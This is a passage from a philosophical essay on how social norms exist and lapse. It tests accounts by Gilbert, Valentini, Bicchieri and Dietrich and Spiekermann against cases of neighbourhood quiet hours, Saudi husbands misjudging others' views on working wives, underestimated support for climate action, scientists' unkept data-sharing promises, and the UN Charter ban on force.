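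The need for reaffirmation is plausible, but it weakens the comparison with promises. If making a norm were enough to put it in force, it is unclear why it should expire without reaffirmation. The attitude accounts can explain this easily, because a long silence usually means that people have stopped caring, or at least no longer know whether others care. Dietrich and Spiekermann could reply that the residents of a street, unlike the two parties to a promise, keep changing and have no record to consult, so each new set of residents has to learn what the others want from what they say and do.

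After a year in which every household has been noisy, the norm's survival under the communication condition depends on how people responded to the noise. If neighbours complained each night and the culprits apologised each morning, they may have reaffirmed the norm hundreds of times without ever keeping it. If nobody complained or apologised, despite having reason to every night, the norm has lapsed.

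Making noise during quiet hours does not necessarily withdraw support for the rule, even though keeping quiet is one way of expressing support. People often fail to do things that they want to be obligatory for everyone, themselves included. Conduct also communicates support only if others can perceive it and know how to interpret it, and the same should be true of conduct that withdraws support. The neighbours can hear a drum kit at midnight, but the playing can mean various things. A drummer who hangs blankets over the windows or apologises to the people next door is treating the rule as still in force, while one who says that nobody bothers with it any more is not.

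Still, when nobody conforms, everyone who complains is also noisy. Suppose 51 of 100 residents have to express support. If 40 are noisy, the 60 quiet ones can provide all the support needed. If all 100 are noisy, the support has to come from people whose conduct seems to contradict it, and their neighbours may wonder whether they want quiet to be obligatory or just want to sleep tonight.

Dietrich and Spiekermann thought that mixed signals would prevent a norm of painting doors blue, so they may have to say the same about these complaints. The cases differ slightly, because someone who scowls at a blue door shows dislike of the rule, while someone who throws a noisy party may just like parties. But neighbours will find it harder to tell the difference as the months go by. Openly breaking the norm doesn't in itself withdraw support for it, but it makes support harder to communicate, so the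 neighbours would have to reaffirm the norm more often, or more convincingly, than if most of them kept it.

Breaches matter less on Gilbert's view. No party can end a joint commitment alone, so a noisy household doesn't cancel it, but does give the others grounds for a rebuke. This fits her claim that a dinner-party circle can still have a convention of sending thank-you notes when few people send them. If all the residents openly show that they don't mind one another's noise, they may have rescinded the commitment together, by much the same kind of open expression that created it. But if they forget about the commitment without rescinding it, it seems to stand indefinitely. It would be hard to believe that men in Western Europe were still committed to short hair because they had never jointly rescinded that commitment.

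For Valentini, whether the norm still exists depends on whether the residents still have the intention. She imagines villagers so distressed by news of a violent attack that they forget to queue for the bus one morning and fail to criticise one another for it. In her view they still have the norm, because they would apologise if someone pointed out the breach. In a later summary, she adds that requiring conformity "would be too strong", since people may breach a norm out of distraction or weakness of will, and that the norm is present if they react with guilt or resentment.

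But Valentini also says that someone doesn't really accept the rule of queuing if their intention to follow it disappears as soon as they arrive last. A year of noise looks more like this than like a lapse on one bad morning. If the residents want the rule to apply only on nights when they have nothing planned, they lack the commitment, even if they nodded sincerely. They might still feel guilty after every party, and then Valentini's two tests would give different answers. She doesn't specify how robust an intention must be, so the case may have no clear answer on her account.

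### Whether the norm gives anyone a reason

Gilbert distinguishes having the standing to demand something from being justified in demanding it. The parties to an agreement have that standing whatever they agreed to and whatever the circumstances, but this doesn't settle what they ought to do, all things considered. A resident might have the standing to demand quiet from a man shouting at eleven o'clock that his house is on fire, but she wouldn't be justified in making the demand.

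Dietrich and Spiekermann also allow that when people communicate that they want an obligation, they may create only a requirement that gives nobody a reason to comply. They suggest three conditions that might supply the reason: the group governed itself autonomously, its members justified the rule to one another with publicly acceptable reasons, or everyone consented. Residents would arguably not meet the first condition if they only pretended to want quiet. They would not meet the second if they just nodded at a meeting without discussion, and they would not meet the third if even one resident withheld her consent. Whom the rule addresses also matters. People in Britain could have a norm about the cutlery that people in Vietnam should use, but it would arguably give the Vietnamese no reason to change theirs.

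Valentini bases the reason to comply on respect for persons. She holds that we have a duty to respect people's commitments if these are authentic and morally permissible and if respecting them isn't too burdensome for us, though other considerations can outweigh this duty. In one of her examples, her German father-in-law stopped at a red light late at night in a village, with nobody there to endanger or to see him. Valentini argues that if it would have been wrong to drive on, only the norm can explain why. She concedes that most southern Italians would see nothing wrong with driving on. Dietrich and Spiekermann object that on such a view even one person's attitude could give us a slight reason to comply without a norm, so a norm adds only more people with that attitude.

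Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, doubts that other people's commitments generally create duties. If the whole of France became committed to Londoners playing rock-paper-scissors for places on the bus, Londoners would have no obligation to play. Lovett thinks we should comply with norms when they help us meet our collective obligations, because complying is then our fair share of the work.

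The existence of a norm therefore doesn't settle whether anyone has reason to obey it, especially when most people ignore it. Suppose the noisy street still has its norm because the neighbours keep complaining and apologising, and one resident is deciding whether to turn her stereo down tonight. If a baby is asleep next door, she has a reason to do so with or without the norm. If the other stereos would keep everyone awake anyway, her silence helps nobody, and on Lovett's view she may have no share to contribute. Valentini could answer that the resident still owes the rule some respect if her neighbours really are committed to it.

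## Working women and climate action: when people misjudge what others approve of

The guests in dinner-party circle D privately think thank-you notes are silly, but each writes them because she thinks the others would mind if she didn't. A similar misjudgment may have kept many Saudi women from taking jobs outside the home. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young Saudi husbands thought women should be free to take such jobs, but underestimated how many other men agreed.

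Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. If a norm requires only that people believe others endorse a rule, pluralistic ignorance can sustain a norm that hardly anyone wants. If a norm requires that people endorse the rule and know that others do too, pluralistic ignorance can't sustain an unwanted norm, but it may keep a popular rule from being a norm.

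### Husbands in Riyadh

In October 2017, the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. Husbands in Saudi Arabia commonly have the final say over whether their wives work. Of the men the researchers later reached by phone, 61% said their wives had been working at the time, but only 8% said their wives had been working outside the home.

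The men answered anonymously on their phones. They said whether they agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside of the home", then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. In all, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

Half of the men then saw the true figures for their session. Afterwards, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that sends women advertisements for jobs outside the home. Among men who had seen the figures, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The figures seem to have mattered mainly to men who had not guessed too high. In that group, 34% of those who saw the figures chose the service, compared with 21% of those who did not. Men who had guessed too high chose it at about the same rate whether or not they saw the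 figures, but there were only 126 of them, and the difference between them and the other men could be due to chance.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and obtained usable answers from 381.

| Husbands' answers three to five months later | Had not seen the figures | Had seen the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
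| Wife had one | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
| Average guess of the share of neighbours who accept women working outside the home | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the other differences probably aren't. They are based on what husbands said, though, and some husbands may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

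In an experiment in 2020, a survey company offered 291 women a day's work as interviewers, either by phone from home or in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Before they chose, it told half of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey accepted women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33% chose the mall job and 27% turned up for it, compared with 18% and 15% of the women who weren't told.

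The men in the surveys might have hidden their real opinions, so the researchers checked with a list experiment in the national survey of about 1,500 men. Some men saw three statements about the labour market and said only how many they agreed with. Others did the same with those three statements plus the one about women working outside the home. If, hypothetically, the first group agreed with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference would imply that 80% agreed with the added statement, without any individual revealing his view. The actual estimate was also 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

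### Is there a norm against women working outside the home?

The rule here is that a husband must not let his wife work outside the home. A man who agrees that women should be allowed to work outside the home rejects this rule, but he may still not want his own wife to get a job.

By the account in *Explaining Norms*, these men apparently have no such norm. Only 13% did not agree with the statement, which is hardly a significant proportion. The second condition fails as well, since nobody can know that many others endorse the rule unless many do. The case for a norm is not much stronger among older men. In a 2010–2011 national survey that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 74% of men over 35 agreed that a married woman could work outside the home if she wished.

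On Bicchieri's account, the norm exists if enough men prefer to keep their wives from such jobs on condition that other men do so and think men ought to. A man needn't think so himself. The men could see that few wives worked outside the home, so their empirical expectations favoured the rule. It is less clear that their normative expectations did, because they guessed on average that 63% of men approved of women working outside the home. A man who guessed this misjudged the size of the majority but still knew that most men approved.

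Other figures suggest that many men did misjudge which view most others held. Months later, those who had not seen the results guessed on average that only 44% of their neighbours accepted women working outside the home. In another survey of 703 men in 2020, 84% accepted it and the average guess was 56%. But 59% said their male friends and relatives discussed the subject rarely or very rarely, and these two groups guessed 41% and 44% on average.

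Even a man who thinks that most others accept women working may worry about those who don't. Let s be the share of people he thinks would approve if his wife took a job, and suppose that one person's disapproval hurts him k times as much as one person's approval pleases him. He expects to lose more than he gains when k(1 − s) is greater than s, which means k is greater than s/(1 − s). This threshold is about 1.7 if s is 63% and 6.7 if s is 87%. A man with a k of 3 would therefore expect a loss while he believed the share was 63%, and a gain once he learned it was 87%. Bicchieri's 2006 definition allows for this, because it requires only that a "sufficiently large part" of the population expect conformity, and a disapproving minority could be large enough.

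The experiment doesn't show how many men had the conditional preference. Seeing the figures raised the sign-up rate by about nine percentage points, but many of those who still took the gift card may have had wives who didn't want another job, or may have doubted that other people's answers were sincere. Under Bicchieri's conditions, the rule could be a norm even though most men reject it, but the study doesn't establish that enough men met those conditions.

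### Keeping quiet and pretending

People can misjudge one another even when no one is hiding anything. When people do hide their views, publicly expressing a preference they don't hold because of pressure from others, the economist Timur Kuran called it "preference falsification". In his 1995 book, he applied the term to the sudden collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments, which many people had supported in public but disliked in private.

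In Kuran's model, a person weighs what she gains in reputation by saying what others want to hear against what she gains by being sincere. People who care unusually strongly about sincerity speak first. Others then notice that dissent is more common than they thought, so they risk less by speaking too, until speaking sincerely improves their reputation instead of harming it. Support for the old rule can then collapse within weeks.

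Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that writers on norms have blurred the distinction between preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance. The standard example of pluralistic ignorance is college students who overestimate how much other students drink, and drink more themselves to seem normal. Few of them say that heavy drinking is good, and Ross and Wang think there may be no fact about whether a typical student approves of it. Preference falsifiers, by contrast, know that they express conflicting views to different groups. Ross and Wang expect a norm that depends on falsification to change suddenly once people discover that others are falsifying too, whereas correcting beliefs about drinking usually has slow effects.

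They also criticise Bicchieri's account of pluralistic ignorance. She describes people as privately rejecting a norm they think others support, which suggests falsification, but she doesn't use that concept. The criticism is partly about labels, but surveys of private opinion can miss whether people have misled each other, even when they show that people have misjudged each other.

It is hard to say whether the Saudi husbands were falsifying their preferences. Bursztyn and colleagues suspect that men avoid the subject for fear of stigma, and that their silence keeps the mistake going. In the 2020 survey, men who very often discussed it guessed, on average, that 80% of others accepted women working outside the home, which was nearly right. But the researchers point out that the misjudgement could instead cause the silence, since a man who thinks his friends are conservative may avoid the subject.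 Ross and Wang also count it as falsification only when people express the contrary preference, so silence does not quite qualify. The study shows that the men misjudged one another's views, but it did not record what they told their neighbours.

### Can believed endorsement replace real endorsement?

When a Saudi man refuses to let his wife take a job because he fears what the neighbours will think, she is no freer if he is wrong about them. This is a reason to side with Bicchieri. If we talk about norms to explain what people do, his belief that others object explains his refusal equally well whether it is true or false.

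Defenders of *Explaining Norms* can accept the explanation and say that the husband only believes there is a norm. Similarly, a belief that a house is haunted can explain why people avoid it, whether or not ghosts exist. Bicchieri could reply that norms depend on beliefs in a way that ghosts don't. Money is a better comparison, since a banknote has value if everyone believes others will accept it, even if each person privately thinks it is just paper.

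But everyone's belief that others will accept banknotes makes itself true, because it leads everyone to accept them. If each husband believes that the others disapprove of working wives, this doesn't make any of them disapprove. It may make them act as if they did, for example by gossiping about a neighbour's wife who works in a shop. They would then be right to expect blame, even though they were wrong about what others privately think.

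So it matters whether people enforce the rule. If they do, the woman faces an actual demand, even if the people enforcing it privately disagree with it. But if no neighbour would object, the first woman to take a job would discover that there was no such requirement. Bursztyn and colleagues define norms as social rewards and sanctions that encourage some behaviour, but they measured opinions and expectations, not how often anyone blamed a working woman or her husband.

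Enforcing a rule one doesn't believe in is also a form of preference falsification. So the belief that others endorse a rule comes closer to replacing real endorsement when people have misled one another than when they have only kept quiet.

Even then, something is missing by the account in *Explaining Norms*, which says that norms serve to give people recognised rights to make demands. A neighbour who pretends to be shocked doesn't think he has a right to object. The husband gives in because he thinks the neighbour believes he has one, and an honest conversation between them would probably end the neighbour's standing to complain. A rule that people really endorse doesn't have this weakness, so whether people are right about what others approve of matters for predicting how long a rule will last, as well as for deciding what to call it.

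### Climate action in 125 countries

With climate change, the worry is that people fail to notice support that exists. In 2024 Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. According to a summary by the research institute IZA, *Broad majority of global population supports climate action*, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in most countries in 2021 and 2022, by phone in richer countries and in person in poorer ones.

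Overall, 69% of respondents said they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, they guessed that 43% of others in their country would do the same, according to Our World in Data. People guessed too low in every country, according to the project's website, the University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey*. A larger share, 86%, said that people in their country should try to fight global warming.

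The survey may overstate how many people would actually give 1% of their income, since respondents only had to say on the phone that they would, and the interviewers collected no money. The researchers told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*, that support in their survey doesn't amount to support for a specific policy such as a carbon tax.

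The figures also concern two different rules. The 86% endorsed trying to fight global warming, which someone could do by switching off a light. The 69% and the 43% concern giving up 1% of income, and someone can be willing to give it without thinking that everyone ought to. The researchers did not report what people believed about others' endorsement of either rule. The survey therefore can't show whether the second condition of *Explaining Norms* fails, although people this pessimistic about others' willingness to give may well be pessimistic about their opinions too.

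### How wrong are the guesses?

A gap between the average answer and the average guess can have several causes. For example, someone asked how many of her compatriots are willing to contribute may think about how many would actually pay. If the 69% who say they are willing exaggerate, her guess of 43% could be closer to the truth than their answers.

Guesses about very popular views also have more room to be too low than too high. If the true share is 87%, a guess can be at most 13 points too high but up to 87 points too low. A man who has no idea and guesses 50% is counted as underestimating the share by 37 points. In Riyadh, men who felt more confident also guessed more accurately, so some of the low guesses may have reflected uncertainty more than a belief that others were conservative. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because learning the true figure could change the behaviour of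 someone who had no firm belief.

The wording of the question also matters. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports on more than 143,000 interviews in 140 countries in 2025. Worldwide, 75% of people thought that climate change was at least a somewhat serious threat to their country, and 75% believed that most others there thought so. The question was about concern, not about paying for anything, so these figures don't show that the misjudgement has gone.

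The report does find a gap in high-income countries, where 49% saw a very serious threat and only 20% believed that most others did. But this gap doesn't measure error. In a country where 49% see such a threat, anyone who says that most people don't is right. If everybody there said so, the gap would be 49 points even though nobody was wrong.

Even so, some of the misjudgement is probably genuine, and it doesn't come only from people generalising from their friends. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reanalyses an American survey to study the effect of homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. Even Democrats underestimated how many Americans worried about climate change, by about 17 percentage points. If they had assumed that the country was like their own circle, they would probably have overestimated it. The researchers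 behind the 125-country survey suggest other causes, including media attention to a small number of sceptics. They also think that people may take slow progress on climate change as a sign that others don't care. Neither explanation requires anyone to have hidden an opinion, so this may be pluralistic ignorance without preference falsification.

### Does the climate rule meet the two conditions?

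An American study by the same four researchers, *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to meeting the accounts' requirements. They surveyed 8,000 adults in the spring of 2021, and 79% thought people in the United States should try to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that 61% thought so, and 76% of respondents guessed too low. About 62% said they tried to fight it themselves, so by their own account most people already conformed to this rather undemanding rule.

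The first condition of *Explaining Norms* seems to hold, provided that people meant "should" as a requirement rather than a recommendation. Whether the second holds depends on how many people know that a significant proportion endorse the rule, and the average guess doesn't show this. Suppose that a significant proportion means more than half. If 76 people in 100 guessed that 52% endorsed the rule and the other 24 guessed 90%, the average guess would be about 61%, and everyone would correctly believe that a majority endorsed it. If 50 guessed 45%, 26 guessed 70% and 24 guessed 85%, the average would also be about 61%, but half would believe that most people didn't endorse the rule. Both examples fit the published figures.

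The second condition could fail even where most guesses fall on the right side of the threshold because, like the dreamers' true beliefs, a lucky guess isn't knowledge.

The more important evidence for Bicchieri is what people did with money. Each respondent divided $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, and the researchers carried out the choices of a few respondents picked at random. In the second wave of 6,000 people, some first learned that 62% of Americans tried to fight global warming, and others that 79% thought people should. The message about what people did raised the average donation by $12 (4.7%), and the message about what they approved of raised it by $16 (6.3%), which implies that people who saw neither message gave about $255.

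What people believe about others affects how much they give, but only slightly, at least after a single message. An average rise of $16 could mean that everyone gave slightly more, or that one person in ten gave $160 more and the rest didn't change. It therefore doesn't show how many people give on condition that others do, which we need to know to apply Bicchieri's account. The $255 doesn't show how many would give regardless, because those donors already had beliefs about other Americans and some may have given because of them.

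## Sharing research data: when the rule people keep is not the one they state

Interviewers asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but did not collect the money. Scientists make a similar offer when they write in a paper that its data are available on request. Several researchers have requested such data, and most of the scientists they wrote to sent none.

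Scientists seldom share their data, though they appear to have a norm of sharing. The rule they actually follow may only require them to say that they will share, or they may admire sharing without demanding it of anyone.

### Merton's norms of science

Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) is a classic statement of the idea that scientists owe one another their results. Merton, a sociologist, described four norms. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Disinterestedness requires them not to bend their work to private ends, and organized skepticism requires them to withhold judgement until they have examined the evidence. The fourth, which Merton called "communism", makes findings the common property of the scientific community. A discoverer can claim recognition, for instance by having a law named after her, but gets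 no special right to decide who uses the discovery.

Secrecy is the opposite of this last norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but felt that such a man was "selfish and anti-social". Merton thought these words instructive because people would hardly use them to describe someone who was merely modest.

No code listed the four norms, so Merton inferred them from scientists' habits, their writings and their indignation at breaches. This method works even when many people break the norm. In the First World War, scientists on each side broke the norm of universalism themselves while dismissing the other side's work as nationalistic. Merton pointed out that nationalistic bias is a disgrace only by the standard of universalism.

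Merton wrote about findings, though, and a scientist can publish a finding without sharing the data behind it. Merton noted that scientists also have a selfish reason to publish, because they get recognition only for what others can read. They get hardly any recognition for sending their data to a stranger, who may find a mistake in it.

### What scientists report about themselves and their colleagues

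In *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries report on a survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. According to BITSS's *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*, the researchers asked respondents how far they agreed with Merton's norms, how far they followed them, and how far they thought other scientists did. They also asked about counternorms, such as secrecy in place of common ownership.

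*The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* summarises the results as showing that respondents subscribed to the norms more than to the counternorms. But on average they thought that other scientists acted on the counternorms more than on the norms, especially in competitive fields. The ideals respondents professed differed most from what they thought their colleagues typically did, so presumably they thought they lived up to the ideals better themselves.

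This design measures three of the four quantities: endorsement, conduct (as respondents describe it) and empirical expectations. Unlike the survey of American drivers, it measures them all for the same norms. It doesn't measure normative expectations, because respondents didn't report what they thought other scientists endorsed. A scientist who sees her colleagues keeping secrets may conclude that they approve of secrecy, and she may be as wrong as the Saudi husbands were about their neighbours.

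Respondents' descriptions of their own conduct are the weakest part of the evidence. If most scientists keep the norms, most of their colleagues do too, so unless the sample was unusually virtuous, respondents were flattering themselves or being unfair to their colleagues. Neuroscience News reports a survey of more than 11,000 researchers in which 44% thought they followed good research practice better than their peers and 1% thought they did worse. One of the study's researchers called this a statistical impossibility. It could be true if the 1% were bad enough to lower the average by themselves, but self-flattery is much more likely.

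Endorsement of common ownership may also be weaker than the 2007 survey suggests. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* finds only a small majority of researchers committed to it. In a British study by Bruce Macfarlane and Ming Cheng (2008), academics supported common ownership but also leaned towards secretiveness and strongly favoured protecting individual property rights. None of these surveys shows how many scientists would share their data if asked.

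### Asking for the data

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested whether researchers share data they have offered to share. They collected the papers that BioMed Central's 333 open-access journals published in January 2019. These journals require a data availability statement, in which authors tell readers whether and how they can get the data. Of the 3,416 papers with a statement, 1,792 offered the data on request, sometimes with conditions such as the data owner's permission. In 2021 the team e-mailed the corresponding author of each of these 1,792 papers to ask for the data. The table gives the results reported in Gabelica's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications*, which includes the study.

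| What happened | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 1,461 | 82% |
| The e-mail could not be delivered | 77 | 4% |
| Replied but sent no data | 131 | 7% |
| Sent data | 123 | 7% |

Of the 123 datasets, 118 were in a usable format. The researchers had predicted that most authors would keep their word, and Puljak was "flabbergasted" by the result, according to The Living Library's *Many researchers say they’ll share data — but don’t*.

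Some of those who didn't reply may never have received the request. The researchers sent the e-mails about two years after the papers appeared and didn't look for newer addresses or write to co-authors. Chuan-Peng Lab's *Most data are available upon request* describes a project that traced authors' current addresses first, and its title suggests a much better result. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026) covers 377 requests for information. Authors were more likely to reply when the request went to an address other than the one in the paper, and when they knew the person asking.

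Many authors had also promised data only on *reasonable* request. One complained that preparing the data was not worth it for researchers who had no interest in the data itself. An author who thought a request was reasonable only if it came from somebody who wanted to use the data may not have broken his stated rule by ignoring these researchers.

This excuse is harder to make to the psychologist Ian Hussey, who needed data for an analysis combining several studies. *Data is not available upon request* (Hussey, 2025) describes his requests for data from 52 papers, published from 2018 to 2022, that used a particular psychological test. He wrote to at least two authors per paper and got a reply about 43 papers, but received data for only 14. Of the 18 papers that promised data on request, 3 led to data, compared with 8 of the 31 that had no statement. With so few papers, the difference could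 be due to chance, but there is no sign that a promise makes sharing more likely. Hussey had criticised research using this test, which he admits may have made some authors wary of him.

An earlier study in Gabelica's thesis allows a similar comparison among 619 clinical trials in anaesthesiology journals, 24 of which had a data-sharing statement. Researchers shared data from one of these 24 trials and from 23 of the other 595, about 4% of each group.

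In another study, *Data sharing statements*, researchers e-mailed 419 authors in clinical research who had offered to share data on request. Of the 137 who answered, 43 were able or willing to share data for checking the main result, 49 set conditions and 26 refused. These answers may overstate how much data the authors would have sent. Authors told Hussey they could and would share the data for 22 papers, but he received only 14 sets.

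### A broken norm, a norm of declaring, or an ideal

A low rate of sharing could mean several things. Scientists may have a norm of sharing and break it, as the Moldovan swimmers break theirs. They may instead have a norm of saying they will share, and follow that. Or sharing may be an ideal, like visiting elderly relatives every week, that most people approve of but don't claim a right to demand. In each case, people would react differently to someone who refuses to share.

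| | Broken norm of sharing | Norm of declaring | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people blame a refusal? | Yes, even if the author promised nothing | Not if the paper has its statement | No, though they may be disappointed |
| Do refusers excuse themselves? | Usually | They have no need to | They may simply decline |
| What do authors do if their refusals become public? | Send the data or defend themselves | Correct the statement at most | Probably nothing |

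### Who blames whom

Refusals annoy the people who ask. The methodologist Michèle Nuijten wanted to check a trial of mindfulness therapy whose authors had promised to put the data in a repository after a year, to be used for any purpose. Her account, *Promised Data Unavailable?*, describes nine months of ignored e-mails. The journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*, told her that it encourages sharing but could not make the authors agree. She publicly named the journal but not the authors.

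Nuijten objects mainly to the false promise. She writes that it is irrelevant whether the journal requires sharing. She is bothered that it requires a statement and then doesn't seem to care whether the statement is true. Jamshidi-Naeini, Brown and colleagues, in *The gap between promise and reality*, go further and say that breaking such a promise may sometimes amount to falsification, and that editors arguably should retract the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, published their editorial but added a comment that its guidelines don't include this among the reasons for retraction.

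If people blame authors only for breaking their word, they may be enforcing the ordinary norm of keeping promises. Someone who promises to lend his neighbour a lawnmower and then doesn't also deserves blame, but this doesn't show that neighbours have a norm of lending lawnmowers. To establish that there is a norm of sharing data, we would need to know whether people blame authors who never promised to share. Nuijten probably would, since she finds it very hard to see any justification for not sharing.

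But Nuijten and the other critics study research methods, so they may not be typical. Hussey found no journal that punishes authors for breaking a data-sharing promise, for instance by rejecting their later papers. Nuijten calls being ignored the behavioural standard in the field. The people who check other scientists' results may well have a norm of sharing that most of those scientists don't recognise.

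### Excuses and silence

Few of the authors who replied to Gabelica without sending data simply refused. In 14 of the 132 answers he lists, authors said that their patients had not consented to sharing or that an ethics committee prohibited it. Another 12 no longer had access to the data, and one had misplaced them. Only 11 said they didn't want to share or take part without giving a specific explanation, and one more asked, "What advantage will I get from sharing?"

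Excuses are some evidence that people recognise a demand. Some of these excuses were no doubt true, but others look like pretexts. Ten authors asked for a signed confidentiality or data transfer agreement and stopped replying once they had it. Four authors told Hussey that ethical rules prevented sharing, although they had offered the data in print. He proposed to keep the data private and sign any agreement they liked, and three of the four then either said the data were lost or stopped replying.

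The excuses may also be for breaking a promise rather than for keeping the data. In the anaesthesiology study, where nearly all the authors had promised nothing, 18 of the 62 who declined to share (29%) refused at once without giving a reason. In the other study, 11 of the 132 who had offered their data in print (8%) did the same. The two studies covered different fields and sorted the answers slightly differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if people feel they owe an explanation mainly when they have given their word.

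Most authors never replied to the request for data, so they offered no excuse. Someone ashamed of refusing might ignore the e-mail, but so might someone who gets many requests and sees nothing wrong with ignoring them. Sending the same authors a different question, such as one about a detail of their method, would help distinguish the two. If they answered that question but ignored the request for data, their silence would look more like avoidance.

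### Pressure and publicity

No researchers seem to have tested publishing the names of authors who refused to share data and then asking them again. The closest evidence comes from private pressure. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten authors for data, and four refused. They reminded the four that the journal explicitly required sharing, but none changed their answer.

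Pressure from editors can work better. In one case that Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues describe, authors refused to share their data, citing ethics and consent, until the editor asked for their review board's documents, which turned out to allow sharing. Hussey also cites a study of the journal *Cognition*, where the proportion of papers with open data rose from 22% to 62% after the editors required sharing instead of encouraging it. So many authors who don't share their data could. But authors who share because an editor insists may only want to be published, so their conduct doesn't show that they think other scientists have a right to the data.

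A test of whether publicity makes authors share their data would have to include authors who had promised to share and authors who hadn't. If both groups started sharing once their refusals were public, this would support a norm of sharing. If only those who had promised did, they would probably be protecting their reputation for honesty. Authors who think others only require them to state whether their data are available could respond to criticism by changing their statement to "not available".

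### Is declaring a norm?

Authors do include data availability statements. Among the papers Hussey examined, the proportion with a statement rose from none in 2018 to all in 2022, while sharing on request showed no such trend. Federer, Belter and colleagues (2018) found in *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* that papers without a statement became rarer after the journal began to require one. In Gabelica's sample of BioMed Central papers, 98% had a statement.

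But this may be obedience to editors rather than an informal norm among scientists. Where editors don't require a data-sharing statement, authors seldom include one. Only 24 of the 619 anaesthesiology trials had one. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compares trials from before and after an international committee of medical editors called for statements. None of the 65 earlier trials had a statement, compared with 11 of the 65 later ones, and only 5 of those 11 offered data. The researchers couldn't reach anyone about those five. They obtained data for 2 of the 65 trials in each group.

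The editors' requirement also doesn't explain why authors promise so much. In Gabelica's sample, 95 papers stated that the data were not available to anyone under any circumstances, and the journals published them. An author who meant to keep her data could have written the same. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* mentions a suspicion that authors promise data to get through editorial review. They may also be lazy, since publishers supply sample wordings and "available on reasonable request" doesn't require an author to do anything that day.

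If authors promise data because refusing would look bad, they must believe that somebody thinks they ought to share. A norm of merely declaring that data are available would then depend on other people valuing sharing itself, as an ideal if not as a norm, because otherwise the promise would not make authors look better. It would also depend on readers putting some trust in the promises, and Nuijten already warns against taking "available upon request" too seriously.

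According to *Explaining Norms*, sharing could still be a norm if enough scientists think it obligatory and enough of them know this, but the surveys don't establish either. For Bicchieri, the question is whether authors would share if they believed that most others did and expected them to. The respondents in 2007 thought poorly of their colleagues' conduct, so many scientists may not hold both beliefs.

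On Dietrich and Spiekermann's account, the statements are weak evidence of a norm. An author who offers data on request tells readers what she will do, not that she wants every scientist to be required to do the same. Even thousands of sincere promises like hers would not amount to a norm of sharing unless the authors also communicated that they wanted sharing to be obligatory.

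## The ban on the use of force: how breaches are treated

Powerful states have broken the ban on the use of force many times. A government that attacks another country usually gives a reason, unlike the scientists who withheld their data, most of whom never answered the request for it. Other governments usually say what they think of the reason, and international lawyers rely heavily on these exchanges when they argue about whether the ban still exists.

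The ban is in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter of 1945, which commits members not to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. The international lawyer Thomas Franck, in *The Jus ad Bellum in the age of weapons of mass destruction*, lists two exceptions. States may use force in response to an armed attack on a member, or when the Security Council has found a threat to the peace.

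### Treaty law and custom

The Charter binds its members because they agreed to it, but customary international law binds states without their signing anything. Lawyers identify its rules by looking for a general practice among states and for *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice or, for some rules, permits it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, gives an example of practice without *opinio juris* in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018): the red carpets that states roll out for visiting heads of state. No government thinks that the law requires a carpet, so this is only a usage. If a state follows a supposed rule while announcing that no such rule exists, its conduct may not help to establish the rule. Together, the two elements closely resemble Hart's combination of conduct and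 acceptance, with states in place of people.

Article 2(4) of the Charter could remain valid treaty law after states had stopped treating the ban as a requirement, much as the Third Hague Convention stayed formally in force after states began to ignore it. Breaches don't by themselves repeal a treaty. When one party violates an essential provision, another may have the right to end or suspend the treaty, but it has to exercise that right. Customary law is closer to a social norm, because it depends on what states do and accept.

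Custom is also harder to prove here because nearly every state belongs to the UN. When a state follows a rule because a treaty requires it, the Commission does not treat that compliance as evidence that the state accepts the rule as custom. If Peru refrains from attacking Chile because the Charter forbids it, Peru is following the ban, but its restraint is not evidence of a custom. Whether Peru has the Charter or custom in mind hardly matters to the question of whether states have a norm against using force.

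### Franck and Henkin

In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), Franck argued from the record of breaches that the ban was dead. His cases include Vietnam, the 1958 crisis in Lebanon and the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. He concluded that states, above all the superpowers, had usually put national interest before treaty obligations, and that a rule like Article 2(4) had little control over what they did.

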